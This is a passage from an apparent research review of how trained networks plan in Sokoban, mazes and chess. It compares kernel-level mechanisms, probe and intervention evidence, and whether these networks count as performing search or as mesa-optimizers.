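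This result is weaker evidence about which kernels matter. The multiplier strengthened every recurrent kernel, including those that carry stopping signals, copy box plans to the agent's channels and make directions compete. Scaling only the kernels of the path channels worked less well. If only path extension had to get stronger, we would expect this narrower change to work at least as well. Perhaps the path channels must stay in balance with the channels that mark targets and help to stop a path. Scaling all the weights in the network also worked less well.

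#### Too much steering

Steering with a factor of 1.2 lets the network plan farther, but the path still fades on much larger levels. A larger factor can help, though Taufeeque and colleagues found that it also makes the network brittle. With a factor of 1.4 on the 40×40 backtracking level, the plan got stuck in a loop. The network couldn't back out and try another path, and the activations on other squares changed rapidly and at random.

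The simple model fits these results better if $g$ starts at 0.8 instead of 0.9. Multiplying by 1.2 then gives 0.96, so the path still fades, but it takes 39 squares to drop to a fifth of its strength instead of 7. Multiplying by 1.4 gives 1.12. When $g$ is above 1, each square passes on more than it received, so a signal travelling around a loop of squares returns stronger and keeps the loop active without outside input.

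No single value of $g$ can describe the real network. Turn kernels are weaker than linear kernels, so a path probably loses more strength at a corner than on a straight stretch. The gates also multiply signals, so if a path supplies most of the input to both $i$ and $o$, scaling the kernels by 1.2 multiplies a weak activation by up to 1.44. The model still shows why a moderate increase in kernel strength can help while a slightly larger one does harm.

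The paper contradicts itself about which multiplier solved a 40×40 level. The main text reports 1.4, while the appendix reports 1.2 and shows 1.4 getting stuck. The appendix is more convincing because it describes the procedure in detail and includes pictures of the activations at both settings. The main text may refer to a different 40×40 level, or its number may be a mistake.

The failure at 1.4 suggests that fairly weak kernels were an advantage during training. On small boards, weaker kernels still reach most targets, and they make a wrong path easier to erase. Running the network on ordinary Boxoban levels with a multiplier of 1.2 would test this. If it solved fewer of them, the original strength would be a compromise between reach and the ability to change plans.

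#### What fading doesn't explain

In zig-zags that are too large, the agent pushes boxes through some of the lanes before it fails. Fading alone can't fully explain the failure, because the remaining route gets shorter with every lane, and the target should eventually be close enough for a path to reach it. The network also solves the 15×15 zig-zag, where the route is probably several times longer than the distance at which a path fades, so it must be able to follow part of a path and plan the rest as it goes.

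One possible explanation is that the agent makes an irreversible mistake before the target comes within reach. The linear kernels tend to extend a path in a straight line. Without a signal from the target to show where the box should turn, the agent could push it to the end of a lane and into a corner. Counting how many failed zig-zags end with a stuck box would test this.

### Levels changed in other ways

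Bush and colleagues tested the Cambridge agent on boards of the usual size that differ from its training levels in other ways. Some have extra boxes, some have no agent, and in others a wall appears or disappears during play. Routes on these boards stay roughly within the distances seen in training, so the tests show how well the agent's planning method copes with new situations that don't require longer routes.

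The network still formed routes connecting boxes to targets in three levels with five boxes and two with six. This helps explain why Guez and colleagues' agent lost so little performance with seven boxes, since extra boxes don't make any individual path longer.

The network plans routes even on boards without an agent. Training never included such boards, so no reward could have encouraged the network to plan on them. The presence of boxes and targets is probably enough to start the process, which fits the encoder kernels in FAR.AI's agent.

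The changing walls are the most informative of these tests. The network replanned around every new wall, even in a level where the box then had to go right, down, left and up, but it took only some of the new shortcuts. The timing may matter:

| When the wall disappeared | Switched to the shortcut | Kept the longer route |
|---|---|---|
| After step 1 | 2 levels | 0 levels |
| After step 2 | 1 level | 1 level |
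| After step 3 | 0 levels | 1 level |

Five hand-built levels are far too few to establish the trend, but we would expect it if a route becomes harder to replace as it settles. We would also expect it if the network treats some routes as complete, as Bush and colleagues suggest.

The mechanism in FAR.AI's agent could also explain why a new wall is easier to handle than a new gap. A new wall can erase the path that runs through it, but a new gap leaves the old path valid, so a path through the gap has to grow from scratch and then compete with the established one. Nobody has analysed the Cambridge agent's kernels, so it may work differently. Researchers could test whether competition is responsible by removing the same wall at different ticks and measuring the old path's strength each time. If it is, the network should stop switching to the new path once the old one passes a certain strength.

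Together with the larger boards, these tests suggest that the agents learned a procedure they can reuse on unfamiliar layouts, but that its signal strength is set for the distances in their training levels. Extra boxes and new walls keep distances roughly the same, while a large zig-zag makes them longer even though the puzzle is simple.

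## Other networks and other tasks

FAR.AI's agent fails on zig-zag levels larger than 15×15 unless its kernels are strengthened. In *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) trained another convolutional recurrent network on 9×9 mazes, and it then solved mazes hundreds of squares wide. Each training example paired a picture of a maze, with the start and end marked, with the correct route, so the network learned from solutions instead of reward and never had to choose a move.

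The network repeatedly applies the same block of five convolutional layers. Each iteration also receives the original maze, much as every DRC layer receives the encoder's output at every tick. During training, Bansal and colleagues ran the block for a random number of iterations and then required the solution after a random number of further iterations, to teach the network to improve its answer from any starting point.

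The recurrent network solved 97 per cent of 59×59 mazes. Versions that didn't receive the maze again at each iteration failed at this size, as did networks without recurrence. On 201×201 mazes, it solved 74 per cent, and in 20 of the 26 failures only one of the 166,464 pixels was wrong. It also solved an 801×801 maze with 20,000 iterations.

The pictures use two pixels per square, so five layers with 3×3 kernels can carry information at most two and a half squares per iteration. Thirty iterations, the maximum in training, can cover at most 75 squares. This is enough for any route in a 9×9 maze, since the longest possible one has 49 squares. Larger mazes need more iterations, and the 201×201 mazes took 2,000.

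### Dead-end filling

Plots of such a network's output over 40 iterations on a 33×33 maze suggest a simple method. The network gives positive values to the start and the goal, and negative values to all other dead ends, which are floor squares with walls on three sides. Both kinds of value then spread along the corridors. Once all but one of a junction's branches have a value, the junction becomes positive if any of those branches is positive, and negative otherwise.

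A small maze shows the steps. S is the start, G is the goal, and walls also surround the maze. Dots in the later maps mark squares without a value.

```
maze                 start
S  .  .  .  .        +  .  .  .  -
#  #  .  #  #        #  #  .  #  #
.  .  .  .  G        -  .  .  .  +

after update 1       after update 2       after update 3
+  +  .  -  -        +  +  +  -  -        +  +  +  -  -
#  #  .  #  #        #  #  .  #  #        #  #  +  #  #
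-  -  .  +  +        -  -  +  +  +        -  -  +  +  +
```

In the first update, every value moves one square towards the nearest junction. In the second, each junction has one positive branch, one negative branch and one without a value, so the junction becomes positive. In the third, the two positive fronts meet between the junctions, and the positive squares form the route.

Taken literally, this rule would fail on mazes with long dead branches. If the dead end at the top right were ten squares further away, the positive fronts would join before the negative value arrived, and the positive value would continue into the dead branch. The trained network solves such mazes, so it must either hold positive values back or let negative ones overwrite them. The textbook method, dead-end filling, avoids the problem because it doesn't spread positive values. It blocks off dead ends one square at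 a time until only the route is left.

Negative values also clear dead ends in FAR.AI's Sokoban agent, but only after a path has grown into them. In the maze network, the negative values start at the dead ends before any path reaches them.

The maze task is also easier in one important way, because the training mazes have no loops. Only one route connects any two squares, so the network never has to pick the shorter of two and would not need competition between directions to choose between them.

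This account is based on how the output changes, not on the weights. The plots show when each square becomes positive or negative but not which kernels are responsible, so the evidence is closer to the probe drawings for the Cambridge agent than to the kernel analysis of FAR.AI's agent.

#### Why the signal reaches so far

Paths in FAR.AI's agent fade after 10 to 15 squares, while the maze network's signal evidently continues for hundreds. Training probably explains much of the difference. The maze network's loss counts every square of the route, so a signal that fades before the far end immediately reduces its accuracy. A Sokoban agent only has to get the next move right and can fill in the rest of the path later. Routes in a 9×9 maze can also be much longer than most box routes on a Boxoban level.

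The maze network also recovers from interference with its memory. Bansal and colleagues replaced its activations with zeros after 50 iterations, when it had already solved a maze, and it solved the maze again. When they inserted activations from a different maze, it returned to the solution of the maze in its input. But in FAR.AI's agent, one stored square could determine which of two routes survived. This difference may be due to the tasks as much as the networks, because a maze without loops has only one route for the network to find.

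### Changes that break the maze networks

If the network uses dead-end filling, it should fail where dead-end filling fails. Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, tested this by changing the mazes in three ways and running the same network, which they call DT-Net.

- **Size:** With 3,000 iterations, DT-Net solved every test maze up to 99×99.
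- **Loops:** When they removed some walls, so that several routes could reach the goal, accuracy fell rapidly. Running the network for more than 30 iterations didn't help.
- **Starting position:** In all the training mazes, the start had only one open neighbour. When it could have several, accuracy on 9×9 mazes fell from 100 to 72 per cent, and again more iterations didn't help.

DT-Net's failures on mazes with loops are the best evidence that it uses dead-end filling. That method never removes a loop, because a loop has no dead end, and DT-Net's output also kept the loops. A network that used another method would be unlikely to make the same mistakes. On 143,000 mazes of various sizes, with and without loops, DT-Net's output matched that of a dead-end filling program 98.8 per cent of the time. The matches on mazes without loops are weak evidence, because any correct method gives the same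 answer there.

The failures with other starting positions are evidence that the network does not exactly match dead-end filling, which solves those mazes. A network that spreads positive values might fail when the start has two exits, because the values could spread into both branches. This could never happen in training. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Knutson and colleagues found no clear pattern in the failures, and some outputs lacked large parts of the correct route.

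They then trained new networks on 9×9 mazes in which each wall had a small chance of disappearing. At 1 per cent, only about one maze in seven would contain a loop, since a 9×9 maze has 16 walls whose removal creates one. Even this raised overall accuracy sharply, but the networks became worse at solving larger mazes, and the group could no longer match their behaviour to a known algorithm. The clearest case of an algorithm in these networks therefore comes from mazes with only one route, which is a reason for caution about Sokoban, where the network often has to choose between several.

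Knutson and colleagues also found that on most mazes, DT-Net's activations end up alternating between two states, while its output stays stable and correct. This contradicts the common assumption, shared by Bansal and colleagues, that the activations of such networks settle into a fixed state.

### Other networks that play Sokoban

Both Sokoban groups looked for plans in networks other than DRC(3,3). These networks are all convolutional, but they differ in their number of layers and in whether they keep any state between moves.

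| Network | Group | When the plan improves | Do interventions change behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(1,1) | FAR.AI | Over environment steps | Not reported |
| DRC(1,9) | Cambridge | Over ticks and steps | Yes |
| DRC(9,1) | Cambridge | Over steps | Yes, in some layers |
| ResNet, 9 blocks | FAR.AI | Across layers, but not over steps | Not reported |
| ResNet, 24 blocks | Cambridge | Across layers | Yes, especially in the first layer |

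#### Smaller and deeper DRCs

Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe for box directions on DRC(1,1) and got an F1 of 72.3 per cent on medium levels. The probe predicted the next few pushes well but was worse than the DRC(3,3) probe at predicting distant ones. The plan improved with thinking steps. DRC(1,1) also paces in cycles early in a level, and thinking steps removed more than 60 per cent of these cycles, compared with about 75 per cent for DRC(3,3).

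If DRC(1,1) extends paths locally, we would expect its plans to be short, because it makes only one layer update per move. Six thinking steps give it six extra updates, fewer than DRC(3,3) makes before a single move. But DRC(1,1) also has a third as many channels as DRC(3,3), which could also shorten its plans. Comparing the two networks after equal numbers of updates would help separate these effects.

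Bush and colleagues trained two DRCs for 100 million steps each. Like DRC(3,3), both make nine layer updates per move, but they arrange the updates differently.

| Network | Unseen levels solved | Extra medium levels solved with five thinking steps |
|---|---|---|
| DRC(1,9) | 84.9% | 0.8% |
| DRC(9,1) | 94.2% | 5.3% |

DRC(9,1) takes more environment steps to form a plan than either DRC(1,9) or DRC(3,3). The kernel account plausibly explains this, since probes found box routes reliably only in layers 6, 7 and 8. If only these three layers extend the routes, a path can grow by about three squares per step. In DRC(1,9), the single layer holds all the routes and runs nine times per step, so a path could grow by nine squares. DRC(1,9) still scores lower than DRC(3,3), so speed alone isn't enough. It has 32 channels in total, while DRC(3,3) has 96 across its three layers.

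In DRC(9,1), probes read box routes somewhat more accurately in layer 8 than in layer 6, but interventions to change those routes worked much better in layer 6. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network may use only layer 6 to change its box plans and hold copies in the later layers.

DRC(9,1) runs only one tick per move, so the plans don't depend on extra ticks. Anokhin and colleagues found further evidence in networks that make a single pass per move. They trained probes for agent moves on a two-layer and a four-layer network. The four-layer network found more of the future moves at first, but the two-layer network caught up within a few environment steps, and the two played almost equally well.

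Recurrence also reduced the number of layers needed in a simpler convolutional network without the LSTM's memory cell. The recurrent version of this network carries only its final activations from one move to the next. This fits FAR.AI's finding that its agent depends much more on the hidden state than on the cell.

#### Networks without recurrence

A ResNet has to form any plan within one pass through its layers. In the Cambridge group's ResNet, probes for box pushes became more accurate until about the tenth of its 24 blocks, and probes for agent moves until about the sixteenth. Bush and colleagues take this as a sign that the network plans the box routes before the walking paths. Interventions on walking paths also stayed effective into later layers than interventions on box routes.

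The box plan was drawn after each of the first ten blocks in four levels. In one level, routes seemed to grow forward from boxes and backward from targets, and a box switched to another target when two boxes had routes to the same one. The network had a successful plan by the tenth block in two of the four levels. The route growth resembles that in DRC(3,3), with layers in place of ticks, though four levels are very little evidence.

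Taufeeque and colleagues' probe of their own ResNet reached an F1 of 84.5 per cent when it read all the layers together, but no more than 63.9 per cent on any single layer, so different layers probably hold different parts of the plan. As expected, the plan didn't improve over environment steps. Their introduction describes the ResNet's plan as causal, but the appendix only reports how well a probe predicts the moves. The evidence that a ResNet uses its plan comes from the Cambridge interventions.

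Nobody appears to have traced the weights of a second architecture on Sokoban as Taufeeque and colleagues did for DRC(3,3). The evidence for the similarities described here comes from probes, interventions and performance. DRC(1,9) would be a good candidate for weight tracing, because all of its paths have to pass through one set of recurrent kernels. In a ResNet, each layer has its own weights, so the network would have to learn the rule for extending a path separately in many layers, and the layers might not all learn the same rule.

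### Mini PacMan

Bush and colleagues also trained a DRC(3,3) on Mini PacMan, where the agent eats food in a 13×13 maze while ghosts chase it. Power pills let it eat the ghosts for 20 turns. The game has no boxes to push. The ghosts keep moving, so a safe route may soon become dangerous.

The label used in Sokoban, which marks where the agent will step in the rest of the episode, worked badly here. One reason may be that every floor square starts with food on it, so an agent that plays well will eventually visit nearly all of them. Probes did better when the label covered only the next 16 steps. A probe that read one square could predict whether the agent would visit it, but a probe that also had to predict the direction did much better when it read the neighbouring squares too. Bush and colleagues couldn't tell whether the network marks only the squares the agent will visit or also represents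 direction, spread over several squares.

The plans usually formed connected paths and developed over time, as in Sokoban. But they often led to a nearby pill or an edible ghost instead of covering the rest of the game. The network also changed large parts of its plans and seemed to consider several at once. This fits a game where the best destination keeps changing.

These results are preliminary and include no interventions. They suggest that a DRC can represent paths even when there are no boxes to push. But the game still takes place on a grid where every move covers one square, so it tests a different kind of goal more than a different kind of space.

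### Networks that can connect distant squares directly

A convolutional network with small kernels can only spread information locally, so finding local spreading there doesn't show that training would still produce it if other methods were possible. A transformer that treats each square as a separate unit provides a better test, because an operation called attention lets every square take in information from any other in a single layer.

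#### Mazes

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) is a recurrent transformer with 27 million parameters that solves 30×30 mazes. One of its two modules updates more often than the other. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, found that its maze solutions largely settle after the first recurrent update. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) also reports that successful runs nearly always find the solution very early. An outline that grew by one square per update couldn't cover a long route that quickly, so HRM must use its longer connections, its several layers per update, or both.

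Miyanishi and Morimura (2026), in *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, measured how far information travels by disturbing the activations at one maze square and recording where other activations changed. In the Tiny Recursive Model, a relative of HRM, 58 per cent of the change in the high-level state stayed within one square along the maze path, compared with 2.6 per cent expected by chance. In the low-level state, the figure was 3.2 per cent, close to chance. The effects of the disturbance spread more widely over repeated updates.

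A transformer can therefore learn some local updates even though its design does not require them. This is much weaker evidence than finding path channels or extension kernels, because the measurement shows how far a disturbance travels but not what information it carries.

HRM also shows why a probe result from one network may not carry over to another. Rodrigues and Kang could read facts about the maze from its activations, such as which squares are on the path and whether the path connects the start to the goal. Removing the directions the probes used did about as much damage as removing random directions. In the Cambridge Sokoban agent, however, adding vectors from the probes redirected the agent far more often than adding random ones. Because one experiment removes information and the other adds it, a fairer comparison would run both interventions on both networks.

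#### Chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) examines the network without the search, when it proposes a move in a single forward pass. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it treats each of the 64 squares as a separate unit. The paper reports evidence that the network looks ahead, meaning that later moves in a line of play influence its choice of the first move.

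In Sokoban, a push moves a box one square, which happens to be as far as a 3×3 kernel can move a mark in one step. Long connections suit chess better than such a kernel, because a rook or bishop can cross the board in one move, and a move's consequences can appear far from where it ends. Chess look-ahead therefore has to link moves that may have no squares in common, which a connected path on the board can't represent.

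Leela's training also differs from that of the Sokoban agents. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), its training games come from self-play in which a tree search chooses each move. The network learns from search results, while a DRC learns only from reward. Look-ahead in Leela is therefore good evidence that a network trained on search results can plan without running an explicit search, but weaker evidence that planning emerges when training includes no planner.

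That study's subtitle, "Learned Priors Override Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network", raises the further problem that a network can contain a look-ahead mechanism and still choose its move on other grounds. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) continues the work with a version of Leela that receives only the current position, which makes it easier to alter the board and trace the effect.

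#### Longer routes in language models

Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested language models on shortest-path problems in a synthetic environment in *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*. They varied the map and the length of the problem separately. The models transferred well to new maps but consistently failed on longer problems. Reinforcement learning made training more stable but did not extend what the models could solve. Extra computation at test time improved performance but did not fix the failures on longer problems.

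FAR.AI's Sokoban agent also handles new layouts better than long routes, though the causes may be quite different. Tong and colleagues attribute the language models' failures to what they call recursive instability, while the Sokoban agent's paths fade. Tong and colleagues used a controlled setting, so their results don't show that today's leading language models fail on long routes.

### The roles of convolution and recurrence

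Convolution limits how a plan can spread, but it doesn't determine the rule the plan spreads by. The maze network and FAR.AI's agent both use small kernels, but their methods differ, probably because the maze network had to mark a route and the agent had to choose moves.

A plan can form without recurrence, since the ResNets form one across their layers. Recurrence should matter most when a route is too long to complete in one pass.

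Neither property ensures that a method will work at greater distances, since DRC(3,3) has both and still loses long paths. A useful next experiment would be to train a DRC with the same architecture on Sokoban levels with much longer box routes. If its paths stopped fading, the limit would come from the training levels rather than from local propagation itself.

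## General search or a method for paths on grids

A program that plans driving routes searches through possible roads, but it can't play chess. Whether a method is a form of search is therefore a separate question from how many kinds of problem it can handle. FAR.AI's agent clearly makes plans, but its mechanism counts as search only under some published definitions. How general it is depends on whether we change the goal or the rules of the game.

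### What counts as planning or search

Bush and colleagues' definition of planning requires an agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts. They wrote it for agents without an explicit world model, so it allows any method of prediction. FAR.AI's agent forms plans in its path channels, and changing those channels changes what it pushes. The evidence for evaluation is weaker. When a path runs into a wall, negative activations erase it, which amounts to predicting that a push will fail and dropping the plan. This distinguishes working paths from failing ones but doesn't measure how good a working path is.

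A network that solves a maze by filling in dead ends would also meet these conditions if it acted on the route it found. The definition suits Bush and colleagues' question of whether a model-free agent can plan at all, but it doesn't distinguish a general planner from a good path-finder.

Taufeeque and colleagues use a stricter definition of search in their 2024 paper, which requires an algorithm to consider many plans, evaluate them by their predicted outcomes and pick the best. FAR.AI's agent considers many partial plans, and on at least one level it represented two complete routes for the same box. But it has no known way to represent the board that a plan would lead to, and it tends to keep whichever route connects first, even if it is longer.

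In their 2026 conference slides, Taufeeque and colleagues define search slightly differently, as an algorithm that considers many plans and picks the best by some evaluation criterion. This definition does not mention predicted outcomes. The network meets it more easily, because the strength of a path's activation can serve as the criterion.

#### Four components

In an appendix to *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque and colleagues divide a search algorithm into four components. The table compares A* with the network.

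| Component | A* playing Sokoban | FAR.AI's agent |
|---|---|---|
| States | Positions of the agent and all the boxes | Single squares, each with a direction |
| Transition model | The rules of the game | Extension kernels and stopping signals |
| Heuristic for what to expand next | Lowest total of moves made and estimated moves left | Straight lines before turns, plus influences that nobody has identified |
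| Value function for choosing a plan | Length of the finished path | Strength of activation |

A* and the network differ most in their states. A* can return to any position it has stored and try another move from there. The network has no known store of future positions, so it can't do this for the board as a whole.

The last two components are also hard to separate in the network. A* uses one calculation to choose where to look next and another to measure the finished path. In the network, the same activations represent the plan and determine how far it extends and which branch survives. The paper describes a plan's value as "the result of an equilibrium rather than a variable assignment", meaning that repeated updates settle on a strength for each path, without the network calculating a score and storing it separately.

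Flood fill is breadth-first search on squares, so it has all four components too. Its states are squares, its transitions are steps between neighbours, it expands every square on the front, and it chooses the move that leads to the lowest number. A method can therefore have all four components without being general. Its generality depends more on what it searches over, and the known parts of this network search over routes for single boxes.

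#### Mesa-optimizers

Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term "mesa-optimizer" in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A mesa-optimizer is an optimizer that training has produced. They were concerned that its objective might differ from the one used to train it.

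Taufeeque and colleagues define a mesa-optimizer more loosely, as an AI that learns to pursue goals through internal reasoning. They say their work answers "agentic mesa-optimizer existence in the affirmative", and they identify the path channels as the learned value function. They acknowledge that the path channels leave out the training reward's penalty for each step but consider this difference benign.

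The claim is reasonable on the looser definition, but nobody has yet shown that the network represents its objective explicitly, as Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires. An explicit objective should give the same plan the same score however the system arrived at it. In this network, a path's strength depends on how the path grew, which is why one missing square could change which of two routes survived. The network's value output estimates future reward but doesn't influence which route the recurrent layers choose. The channels that mark where boxes should go are the best candidate for an explicit goal, but they don't score plans.

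### How FAR.AI's description changed

FAR.AI called the network a mesa-optimizer in July 2024, before it had an account of the mechanism. In a summary from that month, Taufeeque and colleagues described the benefit of thinking time as "suggesting that it is planning". In the full paper, they wrote that the network's behaviour strongly suggested search, while probes of its internals gave "very little evidence in favor of search" but conclusive evidence of a plan. In a revision of the paper, they concluded, with low confidence, that the network lacks explicit search.

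The June 2025 paper had "learned search" in its title. By then the group had seen two routes for the same box compete. This resolved part of the earlier doubt, but it didn't show that the network compares plans by their outcomes.

By the 2026 conference, the paper's title included the word "planning", and Taufeeque and colleagues described a "bidirectional planning-like algorithm" in the abstract. The abstract doesn't mention a value function or a mesa-optimizer, but the slides for the same conference describe the network as a "concrete example of a mesa-optimizer".

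The mechanism is essentially the same in both versions, so the change from "learned search" to "planning-like" was mostly in wording. The abstract is the more accurate description because the group tested each of its main claims by examining or changing the network. The mesa-optimizer claim also depends on what counts as an objective.

### The case for search

The best evidence that the network searches is that it can represent alternatives and eliminate them. It does this by making directions compete and by backing out of dead ends. A rule that only matched board patterns to moves wouldn't need either mechanism.

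The agent can also abandon a plan imposed on it. On an almost empty level, Taufeeque and colleagues used their box-direction probe to impose a roundabout route for the first four steps. The agent followed that route during those steps, but quickly switched to a simpler one with fewer turns once they stopped intervening. This looks like a planner comparing the imposed route with a better one.

The known kernels could also explain this result. The encoder keeps renewing the starting segments at the box and the target, and the kernels extend straight lines more strongly than turns. A simpler route could therefore grow back and suppress the imposed one without the network evaluating either one. The experiment shows that the network can replace a poor route, but not how it identifies a better one.

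The agent succeeds on new layouts and improves with extra computation. Both results also fit a search for box routes. Flood fill has the same two traits, so these results don't show that the network searches over positions of the whole board.

#### Other networks and early training

The same mechanism probably arises in other training runs. The detailed analysis covers a single network, but the latest version of the paper by Taufeeque and colleagues adds an automated comparison with four more DRC(3,3) networks, trained from different random starting weights. All four have short-term and long-term path channels, and their averaged kernels extend paths forward and backward. The paper reports the usual pattern of competition between directions in "most" of the networks in its text, but in all of them in a caption.

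The comparison is less thorough than the original analysis. It labels each channel by how well that channel predicts future moves, and on the original network these labels matched the hand-made ones with an F1 of only 73.7 per cent. It also doesn't repeat the backtracking experiments. But it is much stronger evidence than the similar performance of separately trained networks, because it is based on the weights.

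The group also traced when competition between directions develops. They averaged the weights connecting each direction's channels to themselves ("self") and to the channels for other directions ("cross"), and combined them into a score:

$$\frac{\text{self}-\text{cross}}{|\text{self}|+|\text{cross}|}.$$

The score rose from about −1 to +1 by 19 million training steps, less than 1 per cent of the total. It is exactly +1 whenever the self weights are positive and the cross weights negative, however small they are. The weights had the right signs by 19 million steps, but they continued to grow afterwards. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they conclude that the full winner-takes-all structure had emerged by that point.

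Most of the benefit from thinking steps appears within the first 70 million steps of training, which is compatible with competition helping the network use extra computation. But many other abilities develop in the same period. A better test would be to weaken only the competition kernels in early versions of the network, then measure the benefit from thinking.

### The case for a narrower method

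The main reason to doubt that the network searches in a general way is that it treats each box separately. Its stopping signals come mostly from the current board, so a path for one box doesn't account for where the other boxes will be later.

Ordinary planning programs also divide problems into parts, and a program that plans for one box at a time can still be searching. But it needs a way to check that the separate plans work together. FAR.AI's agent can correct some conflicts as it plays, but not those caused by an irreversible push.

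A second objection is that the rules of movement are built into weights that each work for only one direction. This alone doesn't rule out search, because a chess program also has the rules of chess built in. But a programmer can usually replace those rules without changing the search procedure, while in the network the same weights encode the rules and carry out the search.

Breadth-first search doesn't need to add up path costs when every step has the same cost, because the first path it finds is a shortest one. This weakens the objection that the network has no path cost. But the network only approximates breadth-first search, so it can make mistakes that breadth-first search can't.

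Small, irrelevant changes to a level can also change the agent's plan. They can change a search program's plan too when two plans are equally good, since something has to break the tie. But Taufeeque and colleagues say that the network sometimes changes to a plan that isn't optimal. An exact search wouldn't choose a worse plan because an obstacle had a slightly different shape. An approximate search with little time might, so this is stronger evidence that the agent evaluates plans inaccurately than that it doesn't search.

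The evidence fits a limited, approximate search for box routes, which the agent corrects as it moves. It is much less certain whether the network can also search over combinations of moves of several boxes. Studying the order in which it moves the boxes would be a good way to investigate this.

### Two boxes and one workable order

In this level, P is the agent, A and B are boxes, X and Y are targets, and walls surround the board.

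```
.  .  P  .  .  #  #
.  #  #  #  A  #  #
.  .  B  .  X  .  Y
```

Each box has a clear path. The agent can push A down once onto X, or push B right four times onto Y. But it has to move B first.

If the agent starts with A, it reaches X in three moves and earns a reward of 1, but A then blocks the corridor. B can't get past A, and B stops the agent from getting behind A to push it along, so the level is unsolvable.

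If the agent starts with B, it needs five moves to walk round to B's left side and four to push it to Y. It then walks back, which takes 11 moves, and pushes A onto X. The whole solution takes 21 moves.

The level has 14 floor squares, so two interchangeable boxes and an agent can occupy them in at most

$$\binom{14}{2}\times 12 = 1{,}092$$

ways. A search over whole positions would find the answer almost immediately. It would try pushing A first, discover that no sequence of moves from there solves the level, and try something else.

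#### What the channels can store

In the correct solution, the agent finishes pushing B on move 9, within the range of the short-term channels, and pushes A on move 21, within the range of the long-term ones. The channels can therefore store the right order, with B's pushes in a short-term right channel and A's push in a long-term down channel:

```
short-term right          long-term down
.  .  .  .  .  .  .       .  .  .  .  .  .  .
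.  .  .  .  .  .  .       .  .  .  .  1  .  .
.  .  1  1  1  1  .       .  .  .  .  .  .  .
```

Something also has to keep A's push out of the short-term down channel until B has gone past. In the case Taufeeque and colleagues traced, a planned push to the right held back a later push down from the same square. A's square has only one planned push, so no other direction can hold it back in this way. A is also right above a target, so the encoder would probably activate A's push in the short-term channel at once.

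The turn kernels could make the problem worse. B's path crosses X, which makes the right channel active there. A box could join that path from above, so the kernel from the right channel to the down channel strengthens a downward push on A's square, directly above X. The arrows then lead from A's square down to X and right to Y. Because the path channels don't record which box a path belongs to, the map shows a continuous route for A, even though the agent could never get into position to push A round the corner.

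The target X causes another difficulty because B has to continue across it, but the stopping signal tends to end any path at a target. If the agent pushes B only as far as X, it can still recover by pushing B on to Y later, but it can't recover from pushing A first.

If the agent had only the known parts, its walking route would probably determine whether it pushed A or B first. The square above A is two moves away and the square to the left of B is five moves away, so the agent would probably push A first and lose.

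#### What might settle the order

The trained agents solve some levels of this kind. With enough thinking steps, the Cambridge agent learns not to block the corridor in Bush and colleagues' trap levels, and FAR.AI's agent avoids some similar mistakes. Some part of the network must therefore delay a harmful push, but the published description of the mechanism doesn't include that part.

The channels without labels are one candidate. Taufeeque and colleagues call them "heuristics" because the channels sometimes matter and seem to be active on harder levels. They think these channels influence the agent only by adding activation to the short-term path channels or subtracting it from them. If so, one of them might suppress A's push while B still needs the corridor.

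A fairly simple rule would be enough: delay a push if it would leave a box on a square another box still has to cross. It also works for longer chains. If box C has to go before B, and B before A, the rule delays A and B until C has passed.

A rule that only delays pushes fails when two boxes must each wait for the other. If box A's path crosses box B's target and B's path crosses A's target, the rule would delay both boxes forever. To solve the level, the agent might have to push A past B's target, stop before A reaches its own target, deliver B, and then come back for A. A search over whole positions could find this solution, but the rule couldn't.

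Researchers could test this with two matched sets of levels, one with a simple order and one where each box blocks the other. If the agent solved the first set but nearly always failed the second, it would probably be using a rule of this kind. Similar success on both would suggest that the network can work out combinations of moves, especially if the levels required temporary positions that weren't on either box's shortest path.

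### Switching between boxes

FAR.AI's agent already interrupts some deliveries to work on another box, which is similar to the solution for boxes that block each other. Nobody has explained how the network determines when to switch.

This behaviour is some evidence of coordination between boxes, because a method that only joined each box to a target would not obviously make the agent interrupt one delivery to start another. But the switches might have a simpler cause. The agent's walking paths lead to planned pushes, so it may just take whichever push is easiest to reach. After a few pushes, a different box may be closer, and switching to it would often shorten the walk even if the agent had not planned to save steps.

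A level where the nearest push leads to a longer solution would distinguish between these explanations. If the agent skipped that push and solved the level in fewer moves, some part of the network would have to account for more than the next walk.

The account also does not explain why paths tend to grow towards nearby boxes and targets. A* similarly favours positions with a low estimate of the remaining moves. Finding such an estimate in the network would strengthen the case for search. The tendency might instead come from overlapping signals around boxes and targets, without any estimate of distance.

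### Any target square, but one kind of puzzle

Within Sokoban, the network can deliver boxes to targets on almost any floor squares, including in layouts it never saw in training. The targets are part of its input, so a new arrangement doesn't require new weights. A network that had memorised routes to particular squares wouldn't have this form of generality.

The maze network has the same kind of generality, since it can connect any start to any goal. Adrià Garriga-Alonso of FAR.AI has argued that this technically makes it a learned optimizer, but that it isn't very useful for studying more capable mesa-optimizers because its range of goals is very limited. Sokoban is harder, with irreversible moves and several boxes, but the goal is always to put the boxes on a set of squares.

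A general search procedure can also accept different kinds of problem, because it takes the rules and the goal as inputs and looks for a sequence of actions that achieves the goal. Given the right rules and goal, the same breadth-first search program can solve Sokoban, slide tiles into order or measure out water with two jugs.

Changing the rules of Sokoban would show how much the network's mechanism depends on them. The cases in this section are predictions from the network's known weights, and no published experiment appears to have tested them.

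- **Pulling:** Suppose the agent had to pull boxes. The kernels that extend a box's path would still move it by the correct distance. But the network places the agent behind the box, where it would have to stand to push, and not in front of it. Those kernels would have to change.
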